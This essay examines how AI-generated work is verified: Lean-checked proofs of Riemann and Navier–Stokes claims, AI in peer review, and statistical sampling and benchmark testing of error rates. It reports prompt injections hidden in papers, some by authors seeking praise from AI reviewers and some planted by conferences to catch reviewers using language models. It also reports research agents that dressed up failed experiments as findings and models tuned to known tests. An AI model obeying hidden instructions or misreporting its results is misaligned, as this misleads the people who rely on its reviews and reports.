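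How much it matters that people understand a computer-checked proof depends on what they want from it. If a computer had checked a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a number theorist whose theorem assumes the hypothesis could drop the assumption without knowing why the hypothesis is true. Someone who wanted to use the proof's method on another problem would have to understand it.

Alpöge's release was harder to understand than it needed to be. He said that the Lean code was "full of garbage obviously, but compiles", and that his widely repeated figure of 250,000 pages for a written version had been a joke. A volunteer project that tried to shorten the code automatically could remove only about 8% and never got the shortened version to compile, according to ITHome. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published two rewrites, one of about 300,000 lines meant for readers and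 one of about 76,000 meant to be as short as possible. They had Claude expand the definitions into one long, flat proof, simplify it, and condense it again, with new arguments in some places. An ordinary 12-core computer can build the short version in an hour or two.

A proof rewritten this heavily would normally have to be refereed again from the start. Here people could rerun the checkers instead, and Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo had done so for the short version by the next day. But those were also machine checks, and the rewrites' documentation included a warning that no mathematician had read the proof through.

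Explanations for human readers are coming more slowly. Rubinstein has set out the main argument in 15 steps. One central idea is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but can't be large, and to use the tension between these requirements. His 265-page draft of 22 November was incomplete. By early December there were also expositions of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, written largely with AI, but no complete independent review by people, according to Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*.

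The same report describes an extension of the method to a wider family of functions, which the organisation Axiom Math announced on 29 November. The code compiles, but it assumes three results from the literature as extra axioms. The proof remains conditional until somebody confirms that those axioms match the cited theorems.

### When the paper and the code disagree

Two months earlier, OpenAI had claimed to have solved another Millennium Problem. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced that the standard equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean version. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to find the solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17.

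Lean can accept the formal version of a paper's proof even when the proof in the paper is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) give a small example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They gave ChatGPT a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with a wrong proof that factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked it to write that proof in Lean. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), instead and returned a valid proof, which Lean accepted.

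Bastounis and colleagues also found mismatches between the paper and the Lean code in the Navier–Stokes material. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest theorem in the Lean code is weaker, because it uses m + 5 derivatives, and its proof uses a different calculation. The final theorem may be unaffected, since Lean accepted the proof that uses the weaker result. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean code supports the theorem but that the paper's own argument still needs refereeing. They do not claim that OpenAI's paper is wrong.

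They also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose into formal language is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. So no method can work on every possible text, but a specialist can still compare one lemma with its Lean counterpart, as they did.

NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported in September that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but were learning little from its 166 pages. One of them, Javier Gómez-Serrano, said it was "not written for humans". UA.News' *Clay Institute has not decided on $1m Riemann hypothesis prize* reported that by December people had still not verified the proof with the same confidence as the Riemann proof.

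OpenAI's next release was much larger and less thoroughly checked. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems as an evaluation, and a typical result used about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that many, but not all, of the proofs came with Lean versions, and that OpenAI warned of possible problems in the rest. A company representative said that about half of the results had been published without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

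The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one of them, and the other two depended on it. The company also corrected proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations in 14 others. Three out of 722 counts only what OpenAI had found after a day, so it isn't an error rate. A kernel would reject a proof with a sign error like this one, but, as the polynomial example shows, an AI translator might fix the error when translating the argument into Lean and leave it in the paper.

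When a result has no formal proof, specialists have to check it, and there are few of them. OpenAI consulted an independent panel of mathematicians about the release, but the panel did not endorse the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Specialists have made some progress on the best-known result, a weaker form of the Riemann Hypothesis. By late November they had found many familiar ideas in its proof, Jonathan Keating of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*.

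### Where formal checking runs out

The method also works on software, as long as someone can write down exactly what the software should do. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used AI agents to prove that xv6, a small teaching operating system, behaves as specified. The proof took 102 days and runs to about 1.6 million lines, or roughly 240 for each of the 6,657 lines of program. It exposed 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the formal description of the processor, which the proof assumes is correct. The proof applies to a real machine only if that description is accurate, and the proof checker cannot compare the two.

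In less exact subjects, a proof covers less of the work. *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory* describes a patent-analysis system in which a machine-learning model scores how well things match and Lean checks the reasoning built on those scores. The kernel can establish that a conclusion follows from a score of 0.9, but not that the score should have been 0.9, which is probably what the two sides in a patent dispute would argue about.

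The South African grant check shows how little of a decision a formal proof can sometimes check. It would be easy to prove in Lean that a program refuses an applicant exactly when the month's deposits exceed R624, but the High Court objected to that rule. To prove that a program followed the court's reading of "income", somebody would first have to define the word precisely enough to cover every odd case, and would still need to know who each deposit was for. Most analysis has the same problem. Whether a diagnosis is right depends on the patient's actual condition, and a lawyer's advice may depend on what a judge will consider reasonable, so neither can be stated exactly enough for the kernel to check.

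## Peer review of research written by machines

Proof checkers can handle very little research outside mathematics. Finding out whether a drug works or a new training method improves a model takes experiments, and peer review is the main institution for judging reports of experiments. Even when people wrote all the papers, researchers found that peer review was poor at picking out good work and finding mistakes. AI systems now add to the number of papers, write some of the reviews, and make weak work look polished.

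### From submission to correction

The best-documented example is NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference whose organisers have twice run experiments on their own reviewing. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes the 2021 review process. Authors submitted 9,122 anonymous papers by 28 May. Area chairs, who each oversee a batch of papers, recommended reviewers, and by early August almost every paper had at least three reviews. Authors then had a week to reply, the reviewers discussed the paper, and the area chair recommended a decision. More senior chairs helped settle borderline cases, and authors heard the result on 28 September. More than 8,000 people wrote reviews without pay.

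Finding suitable reviewers is hard at this scale. AI conferences rely on software to match papers with experts. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that, as a result, inexperienced people and non-experts end up writing reviews.

Reviewers mostly judge the manuscript itself. NeurIPS tells them to examine a paper's core arguments but doesn't expect them to verify every line. In a trial at the *British Medical Journal*, reviewers without special training spent an average of 108 minutes on a manuscript, according to *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a systematic review. That is long enough to spot a missing control group, but reviewers don't normally rerun the analysis or go through the raw data, so they are badly placed to catch fraud. *Peer Review*, an overview of the practice, gives the example of two fraudulent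 stem cell papers by Hwang Woo-Suk that *Science* published.

After a paper is published, fixing it depends on someone noticing a problem and persuading the journal to act. The journal can publish a correction or retract the paper, which means formally withdrawing it and leaving a notice in its place. One publisher retracted 8,000 fraudulent articles in 2023, according to Semafor's *AI conference rejects papers over AI use*.

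### Two committees, the same papers

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees, and their successors repeated the experiment in 2021. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report the 2014 results, and Beygelzimer and colleagues compare the two years:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
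| Papers on which they disagreed | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Disagreement if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The random figure assumes that each committee accepts its usual share of papers at random. With an acceptance rate of 22.7%, two such committees would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The real committees disagreed on 23%, but that sounds low partly because both rejected most papers. In 2021, 302 papers were accepted by at least one committee, and only 99 of them were accepted by both.

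Some of the disagreement was about borderline papers, and counting near misses as agreement lowers the 2021 disagreement rate to 16%. The committees agreed less about the top papers. One chose 29 for talks or other special attention and the other chose 25, with three papers in common.

Cortes and Lawrence traced much of the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. They modelled each score as the sum of three numbers: the quality that all of the paper's reviewers see in it, the reviewer's usual harshness or generosity, and the reviewer's personal opinion of that paper. After they removed the harshness, the variance was 1.28 for shared quality and 1.27 for personal opinion, so about half of the remaining variance came from opinions that the other reviewers didn't share. Under this model, the correlation between the two committees' scores should be 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or about 0.50. The actual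 correlation was 0.55.

They also counted the papers' citations over the following seven years. Among 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among 680 rejected papers that they traced to other outlets, higher scores were associated with more citations. Citations measure attention more than truth, but the pattern suggests that reviewers could recognise weak papers but not rank good ones. Two committees may also disagree without either making a mistake, because they value different things.

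### Finding planted errors

Two committees can also agree and both be wrong. Medical researchers have therefore tested reviewers on mistakes added deliberately. *Effect on the Quality of Peer-Review of Blinding Reviewers* (Godlee, 1998) describes an early trial, in which researchers introduced eight areas of weakness into a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports didn't change that.

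*What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) describes a larger trial with 607 BMJ reviewers. The researchers sent them three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or roughly 30% of the major errors. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper had only a small effect. Cochrane, which summarises medical evidence, concludes from a wider set of studies that training may slightly improve error detection.

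These averages may understate how well reviewers detect errors, since someone who has found a reason to reject a paper may not list its other faults. But the reviewers who didn't recommend rejection found fewer errors. Under 40% of them noticed that the study had assigned patients to treatments in a biased way, the error that reviewers caught most often.

Several reviewers will catch more errors than one, by an uncertain amount. If three reviewers each caught 30% of the errors independently, together they would catch 66% (1 − 0.7³). But some errors are much easier to see than others, so reviewers will tend to catch the same ones and the real share will be lower.

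### More papers and more machine-written text

AI conferences were growing quickly before AI could write a paper. NeurIPS had 1,678 submissions in 2014 and more than five times as many in 2021. Recent growth has been faster. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that AAAI, another large AI conference, received about 15,000 submissions for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026. AAAI recruited a committee of over 28,000 people for 2026, nearly three times the previous year's.

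Sites that post papers before peer review have the same problem. Gault (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv, the largest of these sites, doubled in two years. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, mainly blames papers produced with AI tools, according to the Chinese news site 澎湃新闻 (2026). Semafor's *AI-generated papers flood submissions to scientific journals* (2026) reports that submissions to one journal have risen 42% since the launch of ChatGPT and that the writing has become worse. It also describes a researcher who took 54 seconds to produce a fake paper about an experiment he had never done.

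The share of papers and reviews that AI writes is harder to measure. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul et al., 2025) cites estimates that authors used a language model for help with 17.5% of computer-science abstracts on arXiv, and that 10.6% of reviewers at one 2024 conference also used one for help. Semafor reports that AI probably generated 21% of the reviews at a 2025 conference. These figures are based only on wording, so they don't distinguish an author with poor English who used a chatbot to polish a careful study from one who let an agent invent the whole thing.

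Invented references are a clearer sign. Language models sometimes cite papers that don't exist, and organisers of another conference found hundreds of apparent cases in the papers they had received. Anyone can check whether a reference is real, and an invented one shows that no author looked it up. It is weaker evidence of whether the experiment was sound.

### What the new rules can detect

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit AI-generated text without checking it. arXiv requires "incontrovertible" evidence, such as invented references or a chatbot's instructions left in the manuscript. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that a moderator must flag the case and a section chair must confirm it, and that authors can appeal. After the ban, an author can post only papers that a peer-reviewed journal or conference has already accepted. Authors may still use AI, but every named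 author is responsible for the whole paper, however they produced it. Holding authors responsible doesn't itself detect errors.

A careful cheat can easily avoid the ban by checking the references and deleting leftover AI text. Since 1 October arXiv has therefore also limited each author to two submissions a month. Moderators can apply this limit without deciding whether AI wrote a paper, so hiding the use of AI doesn't help an author get around it. But the limit treats productive, careful authors the same as people posting junk, and Gooding (2026) describes a dispute over whether it should apply to everybody.

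Conferences have concentrated on reviewers' use of AI. Many publishers forbid it, and NeurIPS forbids reviewers to upload a paper to a chatbot because that breaks confidentiality. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered its 2026 reviewers two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers put a paper into a privacy-protecting model as long as they judged the paper and wrote the review themselves. To enforce the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the papers for any language model to include telltale phrases in its review.

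The organisers flagged about 800 reviews, checked each one by hand and rejected some 500 papers by the people responsible, according to *Information Transit Got the Wrong Man*, a critical blog post. Semafor says that they caught about 2% of authors. But in an anonymous survey afterwards, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted to using a language model (Dudík 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). The two percentages are of different groups, and only 1,486 people answered the survey, but the hidden instructions probably missed most of the rule-breaking. They catch reviewers who upload the file and paste in the answer, but not those who rewrite it. The rejected papers may have been good, since the offence was in the reviewing.

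When NeurIPS tried the same thing, it misled some honest reviewers. Some authors have hidden messages in their papers asking AI reviewers for praise. Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, found the conference's hidden text in a paper and at first rejected the paper because he thought its authors had put the text there. He changed his mind after finding similar text in a second paper, according to The Scientist's *A Trap for AI Use in Peer Reviews Sparks Controversy* (2026).

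| Rule | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv's one-year ban | Invented references, leftover chatbot text | False results in a tidy paper |
| arXiv's monthly limit | How much one author submits | Whether any of it is right |
| Hidden instructions for AI reviewers | Reviewers who paste in a chatbot's answer | Reviewers who rewrite the answer or remove the hidden text |

None of these rules tests whether a finding is correct. They can save reviewers time, but they change little about the two hours a reviewer spends with the manuscript.

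### AI in the reviewer's seat

Thakkar and colleagues tested whether AI could help people write better reviews. They ran a randomised trial at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which received about 45,000 reviews. An hour after a reviewer in the treatment group submitted a report, a system of five language models checked it for vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper had already answered. The system then sent suggestions that only the reviewer and the programme chairs could see.

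Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reviews that received suggestions, compared with 9.4% of the reviews in the control group. Two researchers compared the old and new versions of 100 reviews without knowing which was which and preferred the new one in 89% of cases, though the writers of all 100 had adopted most of the suggestions. The acceptance rate was 32.3% for papers with at least one review in the treatment group and 30.8% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial shows that AI can prompt reviewers to be clearer, but not that they noticed more mistakes, because the researchers had designed the system not to raise new points.

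AAAI provided an AI-written review for each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review for its 2026 conference. The system examined the paper's story, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticised and revised its own draft. It could run code and search the web. Generating all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper, which OpenAI paid. The AI did not give scores or replace any human reviewers, and everyone could see which review it had written.

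Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and committee members, who rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria. The biggest gap was in spotting technical errors, at 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents also thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors and overemphasized minor issues more. Of the committee members, 47% said the AI had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49% said it had missed things a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The survey was voluntary, and an author's opinion of a review is a weak guide to whether the review is right.

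In a test of the AAAI system, a language model inserted 783 errors into papers from the previous year's conference, one at a time. The system found 63.9% of them, while the same kind of model given a single prompt found 42.9%. The system did best on errors of correctness, finding 76%, and worst on overstated or misjudged significance, finding 45%.

The tests were too different to compare the 64% with the BMJ reviewers' 30%. At AAAI, AI wrote the errors, another AI judged whether each review had found them, and no human reviewers took the same test. Nobody counted how many of the system's other criticisms were false, which matters because a reviewer who objects to everything would find every planted error.

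In the newest trial, at ICML 2026, the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to a ban on AI and others to a permissive policy that let them use it as they liked. Dudík reports that the policy had almost no effect on scores, decisions or reviewers' confidence, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7% longer. One possible explanation is that more than a fifth of surveyed reviewers under the ban used AI anyway, which made the two groups more alike than intended. The trial is therefore better evidence of the policy's effect than of the effect of using AI.

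### Machine-written papers and expert judges

Some developers have used peer review to test their research systems. A later version of the AI Scientist produced three manuscripts for a workshop. Only one scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it. Intology reported that a paper by its system Zochi was accepted to the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language research. People helped prepare that manuscript and answer the reviewers.

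Kirgis and colleagues point out that a developer can submit many papers, announce the acceptances and never mention the rest. At NeurIPS in 2021, a paper that one committee had rejected had a 14.9% chance of being accepted by the other. A developer who submitted ten papers of that average standard would have about an 80% chance (1 − 0.851¹⁰) of getting at least one accepted. Bad machine-written papers may do worse, because the rejected NeurIPS papers included near misses, but a developer can also submit far more than ten.

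To avoid these problems, Kirgis and colleagues tried what they call a *shadow evaluation*. They found two teams that had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2026 but hadn't yet made them public. They gave an AI agent each team's research question, without the results, and asked members of the team to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when data no longer resembles the kind that a model for tabular data is suited to.

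The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had $3,000 of model use, processors for experiments, open access to the web and six days, including an extension. People patched a software bug and asked for a more readable rewrite, but the agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments.

The original authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. They found some minor results interesting and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own. But the agents had abandoned the ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small and weak tests, and then presented the failures as substantial findings. One reviewer, Viet Nguyen, objected that an agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed. Each agent spent less than half of its budget for model use. Both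 papers also exceeded the NeurIPS page limit, so the conference would have rejected them before review.

AI reviewers noticed most of these problems. The agents consulted several AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and never recommended acceptance. Its criticisms overlapped with the human experts', but it mixed the fatal ones with many small ones, and the agents added caveats instead of starting again. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient AI reviewer, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Because both papers were bad, the test can't show whether a strict AI reviewer recognises good work or rejects everything.

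Two papers are a very small sample, and the judges knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Repeating one experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave similar results, and the researchers plan more tests with newer models. The study is therefore weak evidence of what AI can do, especially as models change. It is more useful as an example of how to check AI research, because the judges had spent months on the same question and could tell a hard result from an easy one, though very few papers will get reviewers with that experience.

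### Reforms for a larger load

Limits such as arXiv's reduce the number of papers without raising anyone's chance of spotting a bad one. A submission fee would also reduce the number, by making each submission more expensive. Suppose it costs $20 to generate a weak paper that has a 15% chance of acceptance. A developer then pays about $133 for each acceptance, and a $100 fee would raise that to $800. The main objection is that a company could easily pay the fee, while a student in a poor country might not be able to. ICML already requires authors to contribute work rather than money by reviewing other papers, and some of them used a chatbot to do it.

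Separate venues for machine-written research would keep it out of the queue for human reviewers. They could also require developers to register every submission, which would reveal how many submissions failed for each one that succeeded. But both benefits depend on authors admitting that a machine did the work. If a paper counts for more at an ordinary conference, they have a reason not to admit it, and the ICML survey suggests that many researchers will break a rule that is hard to enforce. Most papers will also be written partly by humans and partly by machines, so organisers would have to decide how much machine involvement makes a paper machine-written.

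With a registered plan, researchers submit their question and method before collecting data, and the journal agrees to publish whatever they find. Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of such papers in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers, which suggests that the usual process hides many negative results. A registered plan would also have exposed the behavior of the agents in the shadow evaluation, one of which set aside 42 hours for exploration but settled on an approach after five. However, an AI system can run a small experiment in an afternoon and then write the "plan" to fit the results. Registration works best when the data don't exist yet or someone else controls access to them.

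Journals could also require authors to hand over code and data, and then rerun the analysis automatically. Reviewers now take it on trust that the code produces the reported numbers, and a rerun would check this. It wouldn't catch mistakes in the code or a badly designed study. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested wrote a script to reproduce all their results, and the experts still rejected the papers. Some data, such as medical records, are private, and rerunning hundreds of hours of computing for every submission would be expensive.

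Replication goes further, because an independent team repeats the study with new data. The Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported in 2015 that 36% of its repeats of 100 published studies gave a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. A repeat can fail because of mistakes by the team that ran it. Researchers get little credit for repeating other people's work, so somebody would have to pay them. Repeating every paper is not feasible, but a funder could pay for repeats of the findings that people most rely on, plus a random sample of the papers from each AI system. The random sample would give some idea of how far to trust the papers that nobody had repeated.

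The last option is to publish papers first, review them later, and post the reviews publicly next to them. Reviewers could then concentrate on papers that people want to use. The 2014 NeurIPS data support this to some extent, since the reviewers' scores for accepted papers didn't predict which ones would matter. But volunteers mostly look at famous results, and a wrong paper can spread before anyone examines it. OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts got attention at once because they were news, and the company withdrew three within a day. A dull paper on drug doses might wait years for its first careful reader, and a doctor could act on it in the meantime.

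## Measuring error rates with samples and tests

Random samples work for decisions as well as for papers. An agency that can't recheck all of its million refusals can recheck a few hundred, chosen at random, and estimate an upper limit on how often the rest are wrong. Sometimes nobody can judge an output when it appears, so the checker has to wait and compare it with what happens, as banks do with forecasts of their trading losses. Developers mostly use a third method, testing a system beforehand on problems with known answers.

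### How large a sample has to be

Suppose that a share p of a system's outputs is wrong. An output picked at random is then right with probability 1 − p, and n outputs picked at random are all right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If that probability is small, a sample without any errors would be a surprise, so getting one is evidence that the true error rate is lower than p. Statisticians commonly draw the line at 5%:

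(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the sample size:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If 299 randomly chosen outputs are all correct, the checker can state with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the outputs are wrong. To support a rate below 0.1%, she needs a random sample of 2,995 with no errors. For small error rates, dividing 3 by the rate gives approximately the sample size needed. The 95% means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a sample of 299 would contain no errors at most one time in 20. It doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% chance of being below 1%. That probability would also depend on what she knew about the system beforehand.

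The formula leaves out the total number of outputs, which hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. So 299 checks are about as informative for 14 million grant applications as for 30,000. The reviewer in the earlier example, who does 80 half-hour checks a week, would need just under four weeks for 299 checks and about 37 weeks for 2,995.

The formula applies only if the checker finds no errors. To allow for one error and still reach the same conclusion about a 1% rate, she needs a sample of 473. She has to choose that size beforehand, because if she keeps adding checks until the results look good, she will conclude too often that the error rate is low.

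Where errors are more common, the aim is usually to estimate the rate. Six errors in 300 checks give an estimate of 2%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 4.3%. In the earlier example of a $60 check that could prevent a $5,000 loss, checking everything was worthwhile if more than 1.2% of outputs were wrong. Because the interval includes rates both below and above 1.2%, this sample would not be enough to decide whether to check everything.

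A simple random sample also gives every decision the same chance of being checked, however serious a mistake would be. Suppose a bank's lending software makes 100,000 decisions, of which 1,000 are about large loans. A random sample of 300 would include about three of those. A better method is to draw 300 from each group and weight each group's error rate by its share of all decisions. If the checks find errors in 2% of decisions on small loans and 10% on large ones, the overall error rate is 0.99 × 2% + 0.01 × 10%, or 2.08%. If a mistake costs $500 on a small loan and $50,000 on a large one, the large loans account for under 5% of the mistakes but 83% of the losses. The bank might then decide to check all 1,000 large-loan decisions. Financial auditors check a higher proportion of large transactions for the same reason.

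### Checkers who miss things

These calculations assume that the checker notices every error in the sample. If she notices half, a system with a 1% error rate will look like one with 0.5%, and she needs 598 clean checks instead of 299. If she notices 30%, as the *British Medical Journal*'s reviewers did with major errors, she needs 998.

An organisation can estimate what share of errors its checkers catch by planting errors among the outputs they review. Airports do this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If checkers find 30 of 60 planted errors, they probably miss about half of the real ones, as long as the real ones are equally easy to spot. That condition is hard to meet, because people plant the kinds of errors they can think of. The checkers also must not know which cases are planted, and somebody has to make sure no planted error leads to a real decision.

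Even a checker who makes no mistakes finds only the errors that her test can detect. If she compared the deposits in the bank records of 2,995 refused grant applicants with the threshold, she might find no errors and conclude that the error rate was below 0.1%. Mmasengwe Seitheiso's refusal could have been in that sample and been counted as correct. To find cases like hers, the checker would have to phone the applicants and apply the High Court's definition of income. Checking a case this way takes more than half an hour, but 299 such calls would have given the court a better figure than the disputed estimates it had.

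### Shared flaws and updated models

Random sampling still works when all the errors have one cause, as long as the checker only wants to know the error rate for the set of outputs she sampled from. The result is less reliable as an estimate for next month's outputs.

Suppose software misreads the statements of one small bank, which 0.5% of applicants use, and makes no other errors. A sample of 299 decisions has a 22% chance of missing the flaw. The conclusion that fewer than 1% of decisions are wrong would still be true. But if a bank with 20% of the applicants switches to the same statement format, the error rate jumps to about 20% with no change to the software. A thousand clerks would be very unlikely to all start making the same mistake in the same month, so past samples are a better guide to their future work than to the software's. If the checker is an AI model that misreads the format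 in the same way, it will miss the flaw even when the first sample includes affected decisions.

An updated model counts as a new system for this purpose, because the 299 clean checks were of the old model and the new one may have lost an ability that the old one had. If the developer updates the model monthly, a user who wants to support a claim of an error rate below 0.1% each time needs 2,995 new checks a month, or about nine full-time reviewers. Rerunning the old sample through the new model and checking only the answers that changed takes less work. This detects new mistakes on old cases, but it doesn't test the new model on kinds of cases that have appeared since, and a developer who knows the old sample can tune the model to it.

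### Waiting for the outcome

Banks can often judge a model by comparing its forecasts with what later happens. Large banks use models to forecast how much their trading could lose in a day. At the 99% level, a bank should lose more than the forecast on only one trading day in 100. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, in which regulators from many countries agree on rules for banks, adopted a test of these models in 1996. The bank compares its forecasts with its results over 250 trading days, about a year, and counts a miss for each day it lost more than the forecast. An accurate model averages 2.5 misses over that period.

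| Zone | Misses in 250 days | Chance if the model misses 1% of days | Chance if it misses 2% of days | Capital multiplier in 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 3 |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 3.4 to 3.85 |
| Red | 10 or more | 0.02% | 3.0% | 4 |

Regulators require a bank to have enough capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the 1996 rules, a bank calculated the capital it needed for trading by multiplying its model's figure by the number in the last column, so a worse score could increase the requirement. A bank in the yellow zone could try to persuade its supervisor that it had been unlucky, but in the red zone the supervisor presumed that the model was faulty. Later revisions lowered the multipliers but kept the three zones.

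A model that misses twice as often as it should has a 44% chance of still being in the green zone, so a green result is fairly weak evidence that a model is good, while a red result is strong evidence that it is bad. The chances in the table are calculated on the assumption that a miss on one day doesn't make another more likely, but misses tend to cluster in a financial crisis. The count also doesn't measure how much the bank lost on the days it missed.

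Even so, the test has features that most checks on AI lack. The result comes from the market the next day, so neither the bank nor the regulator can easily dispute it. Forecasting enormous losses every day would help the bank pass, but it would also raise the capital the bank needs.

### Validating models in American banks

American regulators also expect banks to check models that have no such convenient answer. In their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, they asked for validation by people with some independence from those who built and used the model. The three federal bank regulators replaced that guidance in April 2026. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), experts validate a model by assessing whether its design and assumptions make sense, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it as customers and markets change. The experts need enough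 independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed.

This normally happens before the bank first uses a model, though a bank with an urgent need can use the model first if it limits the use or watches the model more closely. It also applies to models a bank buys, even when the supplier won't hand over the code or data.

The guidance isn't binding. The regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. They expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists several older documents that the regulators withdrew when they issued the guidance, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models.

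The guidance also leaves out generative AI, such as language models, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because the regulators consider them "novel and rapidly evolving". They leave each bank to choose suitable controls for these systems. Its definition of a model excludes simple rule-based software too. So the guidance covers a bank's conventional statistical credit score, but not a language model that reads the same applicant's bank statement or a program that compares deposits with a threshold. According to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), the regulators plan to ask for public input on generative and agentic AI.

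The exclusion may be sensible for now, since rules for a technology that changes every few months could soon be out of date. But rapid change also makes old validation results unreliable, so the excluded systems most need frequent rechecking.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

For many decisions, comparing outputs with outcomes is impossible or misleading. A bank learns whether the people it lent to repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. If its model wrongly turns away reliable borrowers, the bank's records won't show these errors. The bank could find out by lending to a small random share of the applicants that the model would refuse, but it would have to accept more defaults.

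Predictions can also change what happens. If software warns that a patient is about to deteriorate and doctors step in, the patient may recover, and the warning will look like a false alarm. Some outcomes also arrive too late to be useful, because a model will be long out of use by the time its 30-year forecast proves wrong.

Later events rarely reveal that a grant was wrongly refused, because the applicant goes without money just as she would if the refusal were right. Somebody therefore has to investigate a sample of refusals to find the mistakes.

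### Tests with known answers

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Developers like benchmarks because they can get a score within hours, before anyone relies on the system. A benchmark is also a sample, but somebody chose its tasks for the test instead of drawing them from the system's real work. The system's error rate on the benchmark predicts its error rate in real use only as far as the benchmark's tasks resemble the real ones.

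Benchmarks also contain mistakes. In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely used programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, and the research organisation Epoch AI corrected FrontierMath, its difficult mathematics benchmark. Faulty problems have little effect on results when models do badly on a test, but the effect grows as models improve. Suppose 10% of the official answers are wrong and a system gets 98% of problems right. It will score about 88%, and about 85% of its apparent failures will be on problems with wrong official answers. A score of 95% would be suspicious, because the system must have matched some of the wrong answers, perhaps after seeing them during training.

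Such leaks are common enough that developers have reported them. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, cites the GPT-4 technical report, in which OpenAI disclosed that parts of several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the model's training data. After a leak like this, it is hard to tell whether a system can solve the test problems or has memorised the answers.

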